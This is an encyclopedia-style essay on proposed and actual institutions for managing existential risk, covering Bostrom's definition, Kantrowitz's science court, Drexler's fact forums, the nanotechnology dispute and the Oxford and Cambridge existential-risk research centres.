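# Cross-disciplinary institutions for managing existential risk from advanced technology

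## Existential risk and the call for new institutions

Since the 1980s, scientists, philosophers and activists have proposed new institutions to manage technologies that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. Many of them were transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. Others had ties to transhumanist circles or were critics of transhumanism. Their proposals range from a public hearing, where opposing experts settle a technical question without making recommendations, to a world authority with powers of surveillance and force. Nearly all would bring together people from several disciplines, usually alongside policymakers, to do work that the proposers thought markets, parliaments and ordinary regulators do badly. Several of the proposals were never carried out, but related institutions now exist at universities, within elected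 governments and at the United Nations.

### What counts as an existential risk

The usual definition goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm. Genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a conventional world war and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because humanity could eventually recover from either. His examples of existential risks include all-out nuclear war, an engineered virus, a badly programmed superintelligence, and the malicious use of molecular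 nanotechnology (bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere). He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but called this a subjective opinion.

The word "potential" makes the definition contentious, and transhumanism explains why Bostrom chose it. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, on a mailing list in April 1998, Bostrom (1998) gave his usual one-sentence account of transhumanism as the view that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limitations and transform the human condition. *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) added the same year that nearly all political thinking treats human nature as a constant, and that transhumanists reject this. Anyone who agrees with him will think that humanity loses something enormous by staying as it is. Bostrom therefore counted a future in which human life goes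 on but never develops into anything posthuman as an existential disaster, and one of his examples was a permanent halt to technology.

A reader who does not want to become posthuman can accept the half of the definition that concerns extinction and reject much of the other half. The choice matters for institutions because, on Bostrom's definition, a body that prevented extinction by permanently freezing research would itself have caused an existential disaster. Beard and Torres divide the academic study of existential risk into three waves and describe the first as resting on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

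### Why existing institutions seemed inadequate

Societies mostly learn to manage danger from past accidents, which have shaped many of the rules on reactors, cars and food. Bostrom argued that this method fails for existential risks, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Governments would have to act on foresight, and accept the sacrifices involved, before anything had demonstrated that the danger was real. He added that institutions and norms shaped by other kinds of risk might be the wrong ones. For example, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half the vaccinated ones, and they quickly published the work in the open literature. Open publication is a good norm for nearly all of science, but in this case it may have shown strangers how to make smallpox deadlier.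 Bostrom also noted that foresight is not enough by itself, since the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

The argument is sound for an existential catastrophe itself but weaker for anything less severe. People can learn from near misses and small accidents, and scientists have sometimes taken precautions before any accident occurred. Sundaram (2023) gives the standard account of one such case in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, although nobody had been hurt and the chance of direct harm looked remote. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on containment rules that became the basis of much later regulation.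 This counts against the claim that only a new authority can act in advance, since an existing profession did so. But the meeting was made up of about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and a single bioethicist, and the organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. That gives some support to those who want a broader membership than one profession can supply.

The market offers little help because companies can't withhold the survival of the species from people who don't pay, and so can't make money by selling it. Insurance discourages danger elsewhere by putting a price on it, but it fails here because, as Sundaram points out, no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

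That leaves governments, which face the difficulty that safety from extinction is a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it paid, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a programme costs 10 and yields benefits worth 100, spread evenly over 100 equal states, so that each receives 1. A state that paid for the whole programme would spend 10 to gain 1, so no state pays alone, and the world forgoes a benefit ten times the cost. If all the states shared the bill equally, each would pay 0.1 and gain 0.9 overall. Yet each would do slightly better by letting the other 99 pay. States therefore need a way to hold each other to the agreement, which an institution could provide.

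How much states will underpay depends on the assumption that they are equal. If one large state took 20 of the 100, it would gain by paying the full 10 itself, and the small states would benefit without paying. Something like this happens with near-Earth asteroids, which NASA was already tracking when Bostrom wrote. He asked only that such programmes receive more money. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, made the suitably moderate claim that individual nations will tend to underinvest.

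Cooperation is harder to secure when most of the benefit goes to future generations. If 90 of the 100 in the same invented example goes to people not yet born, the living share only 10. Each state then receives 0.1, which equals its share of the cost, so even the cooperative bargain no longer attracts anyone who counts only present citizens. People not yet born would gladly contribute, but they can't pay or vote.

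Cost-sharing is also the easier half of the international problem. The harder half is that, with some technologies, a single hold-out can undo everyone else's effort. Bostrom asked whether anyone would be safer if most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology and a few went ahead. Paying the hold-outs to join might not work either, since strategic bargaining over the price could prevent a treaty that would leave every party better off.

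Bostrom recommended an international framework to share costs and responsibility fairly. He also wanted a public watchdog with authority to commission outside reviews of hazardous physics experiments before they took place, replacing ad hoc reviews that relied on the integrity of researchers with a stake in the result. As a last resort, he wanted states to be ready to use force against a country that refused to regulate a technology capable of ending the world, and he did not accept national sovereignty as an excuse for inaction. He proposed little between a review panel for physicists and a pre-emptive strike. He wrote that the question of which policies could produce the integrated security system he hoped for was beyond the scope of his paper, though he returned to it in 2019 with far more drastic proposals.

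### "Forums" and a "social order"

Transhumanists had already called for institutions in their founding statement, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Bostrom announced a first version in April 1998, in the same message in which he defined transhumanism, and said it would "have to do for now". Various people later revised it, and the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ adopted the current text in March 2009. Clause 4 of that text calls for careful deliberation on how to reduce risks and speed up beneficial uses of technology, for "forums where people can constructively discuss what should be done", and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". Clause 5 lists reducing existential risks among several urgent priorities that deserve heavy funding.

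An earlier version, which Bostrom reprinted in 2005 as an appendix to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, has almost the same sentence as its clause 6, in which people were to "rationally debate what needs to be done". The revisers softened debate to discussion and "needs to be" to "should be", but kept the reference to a social order.

Both versions specify very little. They leave open who sits in the forums, whether the forums' conclusions bind anyone, and who judges a decision responsible. "A social order where responsible decisions can be implemented" would describe a parliamentary democracy with a competent civil service and a dictatorship of engineers equally well. This vagueness probably helped people with opposing views agree on the text. The 22 people named on the first version include Bostrom, who soon afterwards wanted states to coordinate against existential risk, and Max More,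 founder of the libertarian extropian current, which distrusted state control of technology altogether.

Baily and colleagues are firmer about limits in clause 6 of the current text, where they write that policy should respect "autonomy and individual rights" and take an "inclusive" view of people's interests around the globe. They do not mention voting, representation or the removal of officials.

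### Earlier hopes for government by scientists

The idea that people with scientific training should steer humanity through dangerous times predates nuclear weapons. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024), a history of transhumanist thinking about world order, begins with two British scientists of the 1920s, the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal. Both were socialists, and the First World War had persuaded them that technical power had grown faster than political morality. Their ideal remedy was a technocratic world government. Haldane at first welcomed the League of Nations as a sign that people wanted organisation on a planetary scale, and speculated that biologists would one day engineer the emotions behind nationalism out of human beings. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead. In the distant future he imagined, most people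 would leave for space, and the earth might become a human zoo, run so cleverly that its inhabitants did not know they were being observed.

Bernal meant the zoo as a forecast rather than a proposal, but it shows where the idea can lead when its author never asks how people could remove those who manage them. Bell and Taillandier use the term vanguardism for the general tendency to assign a leading political role to a scientific or economic elite, and critics have since made the same charge against more recent bodies.

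Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was the first Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, from 1946 to 1948. He opposed Soviet planning of science and thought a world without nations unlikely. He hoped that persuasion through education, mass media and scientific collaboration would hasten a single world culture and so make political unity easier to achieve. He was also a committed eugenicist, as Haldane and Bernal were in their own ways, and he ranked whole peoples by their stage of culture. Shortly after he left, UNESCO issued a statement rejecting the biological reality of race, which Huxley had been reluctant to rule out. This is some argument for institutions that can outlive their founders and reject their views.

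The Pugwash conferences are the nearest thing to a working precedent. They grew out of the manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955 to warn that nuclear war could end the human race, and they brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Russell and Einstein both leaned towards world government. In Russell's version, as Sundaram sets it out, a single government would hold a monopoly of military force, which would make equality, a stable population and individual freedom possible. Pugwash, by contrast, had no central body that could give orders to its national groups or to states. The national groups came to host the meetings, and they differed in character, working methods and fundraising. Pugwash also did not have to mobilise the public alone, since mass movements such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew up beside it, and Russell founded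 the Committee of 100 to organise civil disobedience. Pugwash shows that scientists from hostile countries can keep talking for decades without a world government to convene them. It does not show whether talking is enough, and those who later proposed new institutions came to doubt that it is.

### Two tests and four questions

People who object to such bodies often call them both undemocratic and illiberal, but these are separate complaints. A body is liberal if it respects individual rights such as privacy, free inquiry and due process, and democratic if the people it affects can choose, contest and remove those who run it. An elected world assembly that voted to read everyone's mail would be democratic but illiberal. A board of scientists appointed for life would be undemocratic, but it could still be liberal if it inspected laboratories only under warrant and honoured every right of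 appeal. Pugwash easily meets the liberal standard because it compels nobody, and for the same reason the democratic standard barely applies to it.

Bostrom's pre-emptive strike does badly on both counts. He conceded that many people in the offending country would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions, and he suggested that compensation might be appropriate. Those people would also have had no vote in the coalition that attacked them. His defence is that they would otherwise die along with everyone else. That is a strong defence if the facts are as he stipulated, so the justification for a strike depends on who establishes them.

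The tests are easier to apply to a particular body if we ask who chooses its members, what it may compel, who can overrule or dissolve it, and what it must publish. The choice of members largely settles the agenda. The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar, for example, treated recombinant DNA as a technical problem with a technical solution. Powers of compulsion matter most for the liberal test, and they range from none to the power to make war.

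An institution for managing existential risk is harder to dissolve than most public bodies. Voters can usually judge an agency by its results, but humanity's survival does not show whether this one prevented extinction or did nothing useful. Its officials can also claim that closing it is too dangerous to try because a single lapse would be final. The original reason for wanting such an institution was that humanity cannot learn from a fatal error, but this also deprives the public of much of the evidence it could use to hold the institution to account.

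When outsiders cannot judge a body by its results, they can normally make up for this partly by checking its published reasoning. But publication can also spread dangerous knowledge, which was the concern about the mousepox paper. A body that handles such knowledge will sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, and it can always claim to have them.

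## Kantrowitz's science court and Drexler's fact forum

A body is much easier to hold to account if it publishes all its reasoning and compels nobody. In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed such a body to settle disputed technical facts in public before politicians acted on them. Journalists later named it the science court. The engineer Eric Drexler took up the idea for technologies that could end human life. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, he warned that self-copying molecular machines and artificial intelligence both threatened life on Earth. In its thirteenth chapter, he described a procedure he called a fact forum, and he used "science court" only for a fact forum run by a government.

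### From the Moon race to the White House

As Drexler tells it, the idea grew out of an argument that Kantrowitz lost in the early 1960s over how to reach the Moon. Kantrowitz wanted to launch the parts of a spacecraft on smaller rockets and assemble them in Earth orbit. Hansen (1995), in *Enchanted Rendezvous*, describes how NASA debated several routes and chose to send the whole craft up in one launch, then send a small lander down from lunar orbit. Apollo worked, but its success can't show which plan was better because nobody built the alternative.

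The episode left Kantrowitz with a low opinion of how governments take technical advice. According to Jurs's *Science Court* (2010), he rejected the usual advisory committee in his 1967 article because its members often arrived with their minds made up and seldom had to answer to the public. Reason's profile of Kantrowitz, *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, includes an example from his friend Hans Bethe, a Nobel-winning physicist. Bethe had told a congressional hearing that nuclear power plants were safe, and he and his opponent each had the support of eight Nobel laureates.

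Kantrowitz proposed separating the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, having different people act as advocates and judges, and publishing the judges' results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished people who would devote themselves to judging. These judges would come from fields close to the one in dispute, so that they could follow the argument but would not already have taken a side.

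The sociologist Allan Mazur had meanwhile reached nearly the same scheme on his own. *The Science Court* (Mazur 1993) reprints his example from a 1973 article: scientific judges might be well placed to say whether a given dose of radiation could cause a given number of cancers, but they have no special standing to say how many cancers a society should accept in return for its electricity.

Kantrowitz was well connected, and he persuaded President Gerald Ford's administration to set up a task force on the idea, which he chaired and Mazur joined. Their 1976 interim report set out a procedure for a first case, which the National Science Foundation would pay for. Interested groups would apply to act as advocates, much as firms bid for government contracts. Before any hearing, the advocates would state the relevant facts, and the court would list those that both sides accepted. The advocates would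 then argue over the rest in public, under a referee, and the judges would issue a report containing the agreed facts, their findings on the contested ones, and the questions that lacked enough evidence for a finding. Mazur thought the list of agreed facts was the task force's most important addition, because it would be useful even if the judges never heard the case.

The plan briefly had wide support. About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters attended a meeting on it in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as its best-known critic but ended up endorsing a trial. Both candidates in that year's presidential election accepted the general principle, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had done the same. Then Jimmy Carter took office with other priorities, and the plans for a full-scale test lapsed.

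The closest anyone came to holding a science court was in Minnesota. Early in 1977 the new governor suggested one for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but by the spring of 1978 they still had not agreed on a procedure. Critics said the concept had failed. Kantrowitz replied that nobody had tried it, and his supporters said the dispute had already gone on too long. Kantrowitz was right that it had not been tried, but the episode still counts against his proposal because a science court needs the consent of both sides and could not obtain it here.

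### The trials

A handful of small trials did take place, mostly at universities. Mazur ran the opening stages of one at Syracuse University on whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage lines harm health. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who thought the fields were harmful, gave him a list of factual claims. He sent it to scientists on the other side, who complained that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents found it much improved. Mazur stopped there because he had only wanted to know whether the factual issues could be isolated. The two camps had had virtually no direct contact during three years of controversy, although they had appeared at the same regulatory hearings.

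At Berkeley in February 1983, Kantrowitz brought together the geneticist Beverly Paigen and the biochemist William Havender, who disagreed about the health hazards of the Love Canal chemical dump in New York State. They met privately several times to find out where they differed and then cross-examined each other in public. The meeting produced a list of disputed points on which new evidence might change their minds. Kantrowitz concluded that later trials should begin with the points the adversaries already agreed on, as the task force had planned seven years earlier.

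He did this at Dartmouth in May 1985, when four scientists examined the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. One of them was Richard Garwin, one of the plan's best-informed critics. The scientists agreed on many technical points and narrowed most of their remaining disagreements to specific questions. Jurs also mentions a later exercise at the University of Washington on bovine growth hormone.

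Mazur found in the Syracuse, Berkeley and Dartmouth trials that opposing experts had usually misunderstood each other and disagreed about fewer facts than anyone expected. Some disputes disappeared once one side reworded a claim to be less extreme or more exact. The few that remained could not be resolved, usually because nobody had the data. Mazur, a founder of the science court, was surprised to conclude that it did not need judges. If a panel would nearly always have to report that the answer is unknown, a referee who listed the agreed and disputed facts would do just as well.

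The evidence is thin, however. The people who reported these successes had also run the trials, and Kantrowitz, the host at Dartmouth, had a stake in the subject because his own laboratory had led the development of the large lasers on which missile defence partly depended. None of the university trials is known to have changed a policy. Kantrowitz claimed two successes outside universities, but both claims rest largely on his word. He said that the mere threat of a science court had brought doctors together over routine X-ray screening of women under 50 for breast cancer, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said that the US energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

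The trials also help to explain why governments stayed away. Kantrowitz, whom Jurs quotes, thought Washington was unwilling to create "an institution that might not be easy to control". He was probably partly right, but Mazur's explanation is simpler. In every trial, the side that was losing the policy argument wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. The winning side has little to gain from an impartial examination of the facts and may lose a good deal. Governments are usually on the winning side of disputes about their own policy, so an official science court would have required them to volunteer for a procedure that their opponents favoured. By 1993 Mazur was recommending the procedure only for universities, where students learned from it. He thought technical disputes were resolved no better than in the 1970s, but established environmental lobbies had replaced the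 unruly protests of that decade, and officials no longer felt an urgent need for a new institution.

### How a fact forum works

Drexler's version begins when a sponsor, which need not be a government, brings together a neutral referee and experts from opposing sides. Each side then states the factual claims its case depends on and ranks them by importance. Without the ranking, an advocate could hide a weak central claim among many sound but minor ones.

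Next, the referee leads the two sides through cross-examination and negotiation to find statements both can accept. Whatever they still dispute goes to a technical panel, whose members write opinions on what seems to be known and what remains uncertain. The forum publishes the arguments, the agreed statements and the opinions. It recommends no policy and has no power to enforce anything.

Both sides must accept the panel, a rule Drexler borrowed from jury selection, in which lawyers can challenge jurors who seem biased. He excluded experts already involved in the dispute, who would either bias the panel or split it, and preferred people from related fields. He saw no need to fill the panel with ordinary citizens, as on a jury. A jury of citizens is a safeguard against the state, because courts can take away a person's liberty. A fact forum punishes nobody and makes no law, so its sponsors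 can put technical competence first.

Drexler listed the kinds of question such forums might face in future, including "How safe is this replicator?" The following case and its numbers are invented to illustrate how the procedure would handle that question.

A company wants to open a factory for replicators, machines that build copies of themselves. Each replicator has three safeguards, any one of which is enough to stop it from copying itself outside the factory. Whether the factory is "safe" depends partly on how much risk people will accept, so the referee asks for claims that evidence could support or undermine. The company's leading claim is that each safeguard fails in only one copy in ten million. Its second is that the safeguards fail independently, so all three fail together in one copy in 10^21. The critics' leading claim is that the factory will make 10^15 copies a year, so even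 very rare faults matter. They also claim that a single hidden fault could disable all three safeguards, perhaps in one copy in 10^17.

Under cross-examination, the critics accept the failure rate for a single safeguard, which the company has tested, and the company accepts the figure for output. The expected number of escapes a year is then 10^15 × 10^-21, or one in a million, if the company is right, and 10^15 × 10^-17, or one in a hundred, if the critics are right. The dispute has narrowed from whether the machine is safe to whether one kind of shared fault exists.

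This question goes to the panel, which might include engineers who study simultaneous failures in aircraft and reactors. The panel would find that testing can't settle it. To have a fair chance of seeing a fault that strikes one copy in 10^17, the company would have to make 10^17 copies, a century's output, and the test itself could release the thing everyone fears. The panel could report that nothing rules out the critics' figure, and that examining the parts shared by the three safeguards would help. The forum would stop there, and the legislature would decide whether to grant a licence with a clearer understanding of the risk.

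### Experts under democratic control

Drexler offered the fact forum as a way to use experts without being ruled by them. He did not think voters could judge technical questions for themselves, but he disagreed with some contemporaries who concluded that complex technology must therefore lead to government by technocrats. People had responded to similar problems by inventing representative government and the rule of law, and a fact forum would extend that tradition. Experts would say what is known, the public could watch them and decide whether to believe them, and elected politicians would choose what to do.

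The forum does very well on the liberal test because it cannot search, silence or punish anyone. It does fairly well on the democratic test because anyone can ignore it and politicians remain answerable for the decision. But Drexler's argument has a gap, because two sides can consent to a forum without the consent of everyone affected. Two scientists spoke at Berkeley about the health of Love Canal's residents, but the residents were not a party. Someone with a third view of a dispute also has no place in the forum. A forum's sponsor decides what counts as a side, and so has some of the control over the agenda that the molecular biologists had at Asilomar.

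Critics of the science court had already made this point more strongly. Barry Casper argued in 1976 that choosing the significant questions is generally itself a political judgement, and that facts get their importance from the political and moral considerations the court would exclude. The replicator case partly supports his argument. The advocates examined the risk of escape at length but never asked who would own the factory or whether anyone needed its products. Drexler's ranking step helps because the adversaries, rather than the court, choose the questions, but it helps only those who are adversaries. Casper preferred to involve the public earlier.

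#### Whether facts come apart from values

Mazur dismissed the claim that facts and values are inseparable. He wrote that his trials had never had serious trouble keeping them apart. One can ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal made the neighbours ill without deciding what anyone owes them. He granted that all human discourse involves some evaluation, but values that both sides share do not harm the procedure. He wanted to remove only the policy preferences that lead opposing experts to make conflicting factual claims.

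The philosopher Carl Cranor raises a version of the objection that this does not answer. In *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, Cranor (1993) accepts that many disputes can be divided into facts and values, but asks what would happen with chemicals that may cause cancer. In an invented example, 2 of 50 unexposed rats develop tumours, as do 7 of 50 rats exposed to a chemical. If the chemical were harmless, chance alone would produce an excess at least this large about 8 times in 100. Researchers usually require that figure to be 5 or lower, so they would report no significant effect. A health agency willing to accept 10 would treat the same result as a warning. Both accept the tumour counts, but the researchers are more worried about blaming a harmless chemical, and the agency about missing a harmful one.

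Researchers mainly try to avoid false positives, which add errors to the stock of knowledge and mislead other scientists, while public health officials worry more about false negatives, which leave people exposed to poison. Cranor compares the 5 per cent convention to the criminal law's standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Scientists who serve as judges will probably bring this standard with them. Many laws leave a chemical on the market until an agency has shown that it poses a risk, so a finding of "not established" helps the manufacturer in the political argument, even though it may be an honest finding about the science.

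This is a good objection to judges who return findings of yes or no, but a weaker one to a forum that reports how strong the evidence is, since "8 times in 100" favours neither the manufacturer nor the regulator. Cranor considers more neutral ways of reporting results and replies that only a small class of experts may understand a report free of all policy assumptions. That will sometimes be true, though a competent referee could explain the rat example to most people.

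Mazur's plan to drop the judges does not solve the problem either. A legislature given a list of disputed facts must still decide what to do while the dispute continues, and existing law may settle the matter by default. In the replicator case, the same forum report would leave the factory open under a law that permits a machine until someone proves it dangerous, and closed under a law that requires proof of safety. With existential risks, the burden of proof matters more than almost anything the forum could establish, because the experiment that would settle the dispute is too dangerous to run. A fact forum can show that someone must choose where to place that burden, but it is designed to take no part in the choice.

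#### Adversaries and authority

Other critics objected to the courtroom format because advocates try to win, while scientists are supposed to look for the truth. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial procedure was badly suited to finding truth because it puts fairness and due process ahead of accuracy. Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in the search for impartial judges, since anyone competent to follow a technical dispute has probably already formed firm views about it.

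Kantrowitz's answer to Talbott was to take judges from neighbouring fields. Mazur had answered the broader charge as early as 1973, arguing that polarisation could be useful because extreme positions are easy to compare. The trials support him in one respect: experts who had spent years attacking each other from a distance moved closer to agreement when someone made them compare claims point by point. But the participants in the trials run by Kantrowitz behaved as they would in a college seminar, and no money or law depended on the outcome. If a licence for a billion-dollar factory were at stake, each side would have lawyers, and an advocate who conceded a point might lose their job. Nobody has tested the procedure under these conditions.

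The most heated complaint was about the court's authority. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan an attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science, and others invoked the trial of Galileo and Orwell's *1984*. More soberly, the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin feared that readers would overlook a finding's qualifications and treat it as final, and some critics expected researchers with minority views to lose funding. Kantrowitz gave critics some cause for alarm by saying that the court's reports should have "presumptive validity".

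Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, defended Kantrowitz's model with some refinements and examined whether its dangers could be overcome. The obvious defence is that the court would have no powers and would publish its reasons, which dissenters could then challenge. A secret committee of eminent people receives the same deference but gives dissenters much less to challenge. The concern about deference therefore applies more strongly to a single government science court, which critics called a supreme court of science, than to Drexler's fact forums. If several sponsors run forums, no forum's findings are final. Still, Cranor is right that a report can mislead people even if it binds no one. A newspaper can accurately report that a panel "finds no proof of harm", and readers may take this to mean that there is no harm.

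Lawyers who revived the idea proposed giving experts more of the authority that Kantrowitz had disclaimed. In 1981 William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg suggested expert tribunals that would decide complex civil cases without a jury, and at the end of the decade Troyen Brennan proposed expert panels for litigation over hazardous substances. Jurs wants Congress to create a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction, whose expert judges would hear the most difficult technical cases and, under the US constitution, hold office for life. The experts might well understand the evidence better than a jury. But their judgments would bind the parties, so the defence that the public can simply disbelieve the experts would not apply.

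Openness is the forum's main protection against abuse, but it may be the hardest part to keep when the subject is a weapon. Kantrowitz believed in it almost without reservation. He told Reason that once officials classify technical information, criticism "degrades to a contest between competing authorities". He accepted the need for secret codes but wanted scientists to discuss the principles of cryptography openly, and he took the same view of missile defence. His distinction between principles and operating details works when the principle is harmless by itself, but it would not have helped with the mousepox virus, where the principle was the dangerous part. Similarly, a public cross-examination on how a replicator's safeguards might fail could show people how to defeat them.

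### Molecular manufacturing as a test

Drexler's own field soon provided an almost ideal case for a fact forum. He claimed that engineers could eventually build assemblers, molecular machines that would position reactive molecules to make products with atomic precision. Whether he was right determined whether governments had an enormous opportunity, and possibly an existential risk, to prepare for. The disagreement was largely about chemistry and physics, with prominent experts on both sides.

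They conducted it by open letter. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize, argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that they would not fit. Drexler answered in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already build molecules without them. Smalley then asked how tools like enzymes could work without water, and what they could make if they needed water. This is close to what Mazur saw at Syracuse, where each side had attacked a position the other did not quite hold. A referee would have asked Drexler for a ranked list of claims and Smalley for the exact step he thought impossible.

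Some of the agreed statements would have been easy to write. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones's summary of his own position, accepts that functional machines can operate at the level of single molecules, because cells are full of them. Other differences were partly about the meaning of "nanotechnology". As Open Philanthropy explains, the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative used the term broadly enough to include carbon nanotubes and scanning microscopes, neither of which amounts to programmable manufacture of large objects. Two people could therefore agree on every experiment and still disagree about whether nanotechnology already existed.

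An earlier version of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act provided for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. In the version that became law in 2003, legislators asked instead about "molecular self-assembly", a process in which molecules arrange themselves and which chemists already used. *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin*, an article on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, complains that the government was putting nearly $3.7 billion into nanotechnology over four years but nothing into a study of his proposals, which officials regarded as science fiction. The complaint comes from Drexler's side, but it fits Mazur's observation about who wants a hearing. Drexler wanted the facts examined because he was losing the argument over money, and the officials and researchers who were winning it had no reason to help him.

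The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, eventually examined the question in *A Matter of Size*, their 2006 review of the national programme. The committee read its instructions broadly and included Drexler's kind of manufacturing. It did not call such manufacturing impossible, and wrote that researchers could calculate what these systems might do in theory. But it said nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that engineers would eventually achieve, or the best path of research towards them. The committee favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

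Mazur's trials would have led one to expect this answer, that existing knowledge could not resolve the remaining question. An ordinary expert committee reached it without advocates or cross-examination, which weakens the claim that only a new kind of institution could have done so. But the committee reported three years after the vote, when the programme's priorities were already set, and it did not require the two sides to list jointly what they accepted and what they still disputed. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, written some three decades after Drexler's technical work, judges progress towards his goal to be mixed and blames much of its derailment on social causes, beginning with the public fear of runaway replicators that his own book had aroused. A forum held before the vote could have shown legislators which parts of that fear rested on chemistry that both sides accepted, but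 only if the people who already had the money had consented to appear.

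## The research centres at Oxford and Cambridge

A research centre needs only a university to house it and someone to pay the staff, so it is easier to start than a fact forum, which needs both sides of a dispute to agree to take part. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which is still open in 2026. Neither centre could give orders, so their staff had to persuade governments.

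### How the centres worked

Much of the Oxford institute's history comes from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of its own researchers, who calls it an epitaph and warns that it is not unbiased. Sandberg writes that Bostrom recruited from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and tried to protect his recruits from ordinary academic pressures. James Martin provided the first funding through the interdisciplinary Oxford school named after him.

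In its early years, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had three salaried researchers besides Nick Bostrom, and they took on work they considered secondary to bring in money. Its first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Artificial intelligence became a main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, including teams on biosafety and the governance of AI.

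A 2010 paper on particle accelerators by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg shows what this mixture of disciplines could do. They examined a weakness in existing safety reviews: a very small calculated risk may be smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose physicists calculate that an accelerator has a one in a billion chance of destroying the planet. If one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the true danger in those cases is one in a thousand, mistakes alone add a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. The three found that earlier safety analyses were somewhat flawed and suggested how to make later ones more rigorous. Their work was close to what Bostrom had wanted from his public watchdog, although no one was required to commission it or act on it.

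The Cambridge founders had closer ties to the scientific establishment, since Rees was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. Their centre also covered a wider range of environmental problems. Its researchers published on biodiversity loss and high-yield farming as well as AI, and held workshops on nuclear security, climate change and gene drives. The two centres, which Sandberg describes as siblings, shared people and ideas. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at Oxford, became the first executive director at Cambridge.

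The centres reached governments in somewhat different ways. Oxford mostly supplied individual experts. The UK Parliament invited eight members of the institute's staff to present their work, Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in 2015, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government departments. Cambridge more often assembled groups. In 2017 it brought policymakers and academics together to discuss the Biological Weapons Convention. Its researchers also worked with 30 European and American experts to list 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, and presented the list to the treaty's member states that year. They also helped establish a parliamentary group for future generations.

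The Cambridge centre's quickest apparent success had little to do with extinction. Its researchers called for business school rankings to take account of sustainability, and four days later the Financial Times announced a complete review of its ranking method. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one, because a newspaper could hardly plan such a review from scratch in four days.

### A chapter for the chief scientist

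In 2014 the UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser devoted his annual report to innovation and risk. The Oxford researchers Beckstead and Ord (2014) contributed the chapter *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* to the accompanying volume of evidence. They argued that officials should worry much more about new technology than about asteroids or volcanoes.

Their argument begins with humanity's record of survival. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 500 per century, their chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8 per cent. *Homo erectus* lasted 18,000 centuries, which would have had about a 2.7 per cent chance of happening at a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. The chapter wrongly puts this second figure below 2 per cent as well, but the error barely affects the argument. The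 risk of natural extinction is therefore probably lower than either rate.

Humanity's survival record is an unreliable guide to natural extinction risk, as Bostrom, Sandberg and the astronomer Milan Ćirković had explained in 2010. Only survivors can look back at their own record, so they will find a long run of survival however dangerous the past was. The chapter's calculations do not account for this. Other mammals are a better guide because humans can observe their extinctions as well as their survival, and the chapter gives the median lifespan of a mammalian species as 2.2 million years. Ord and two colleagues re-examined the problem in 2019 and still concluded that the natural risk was low.

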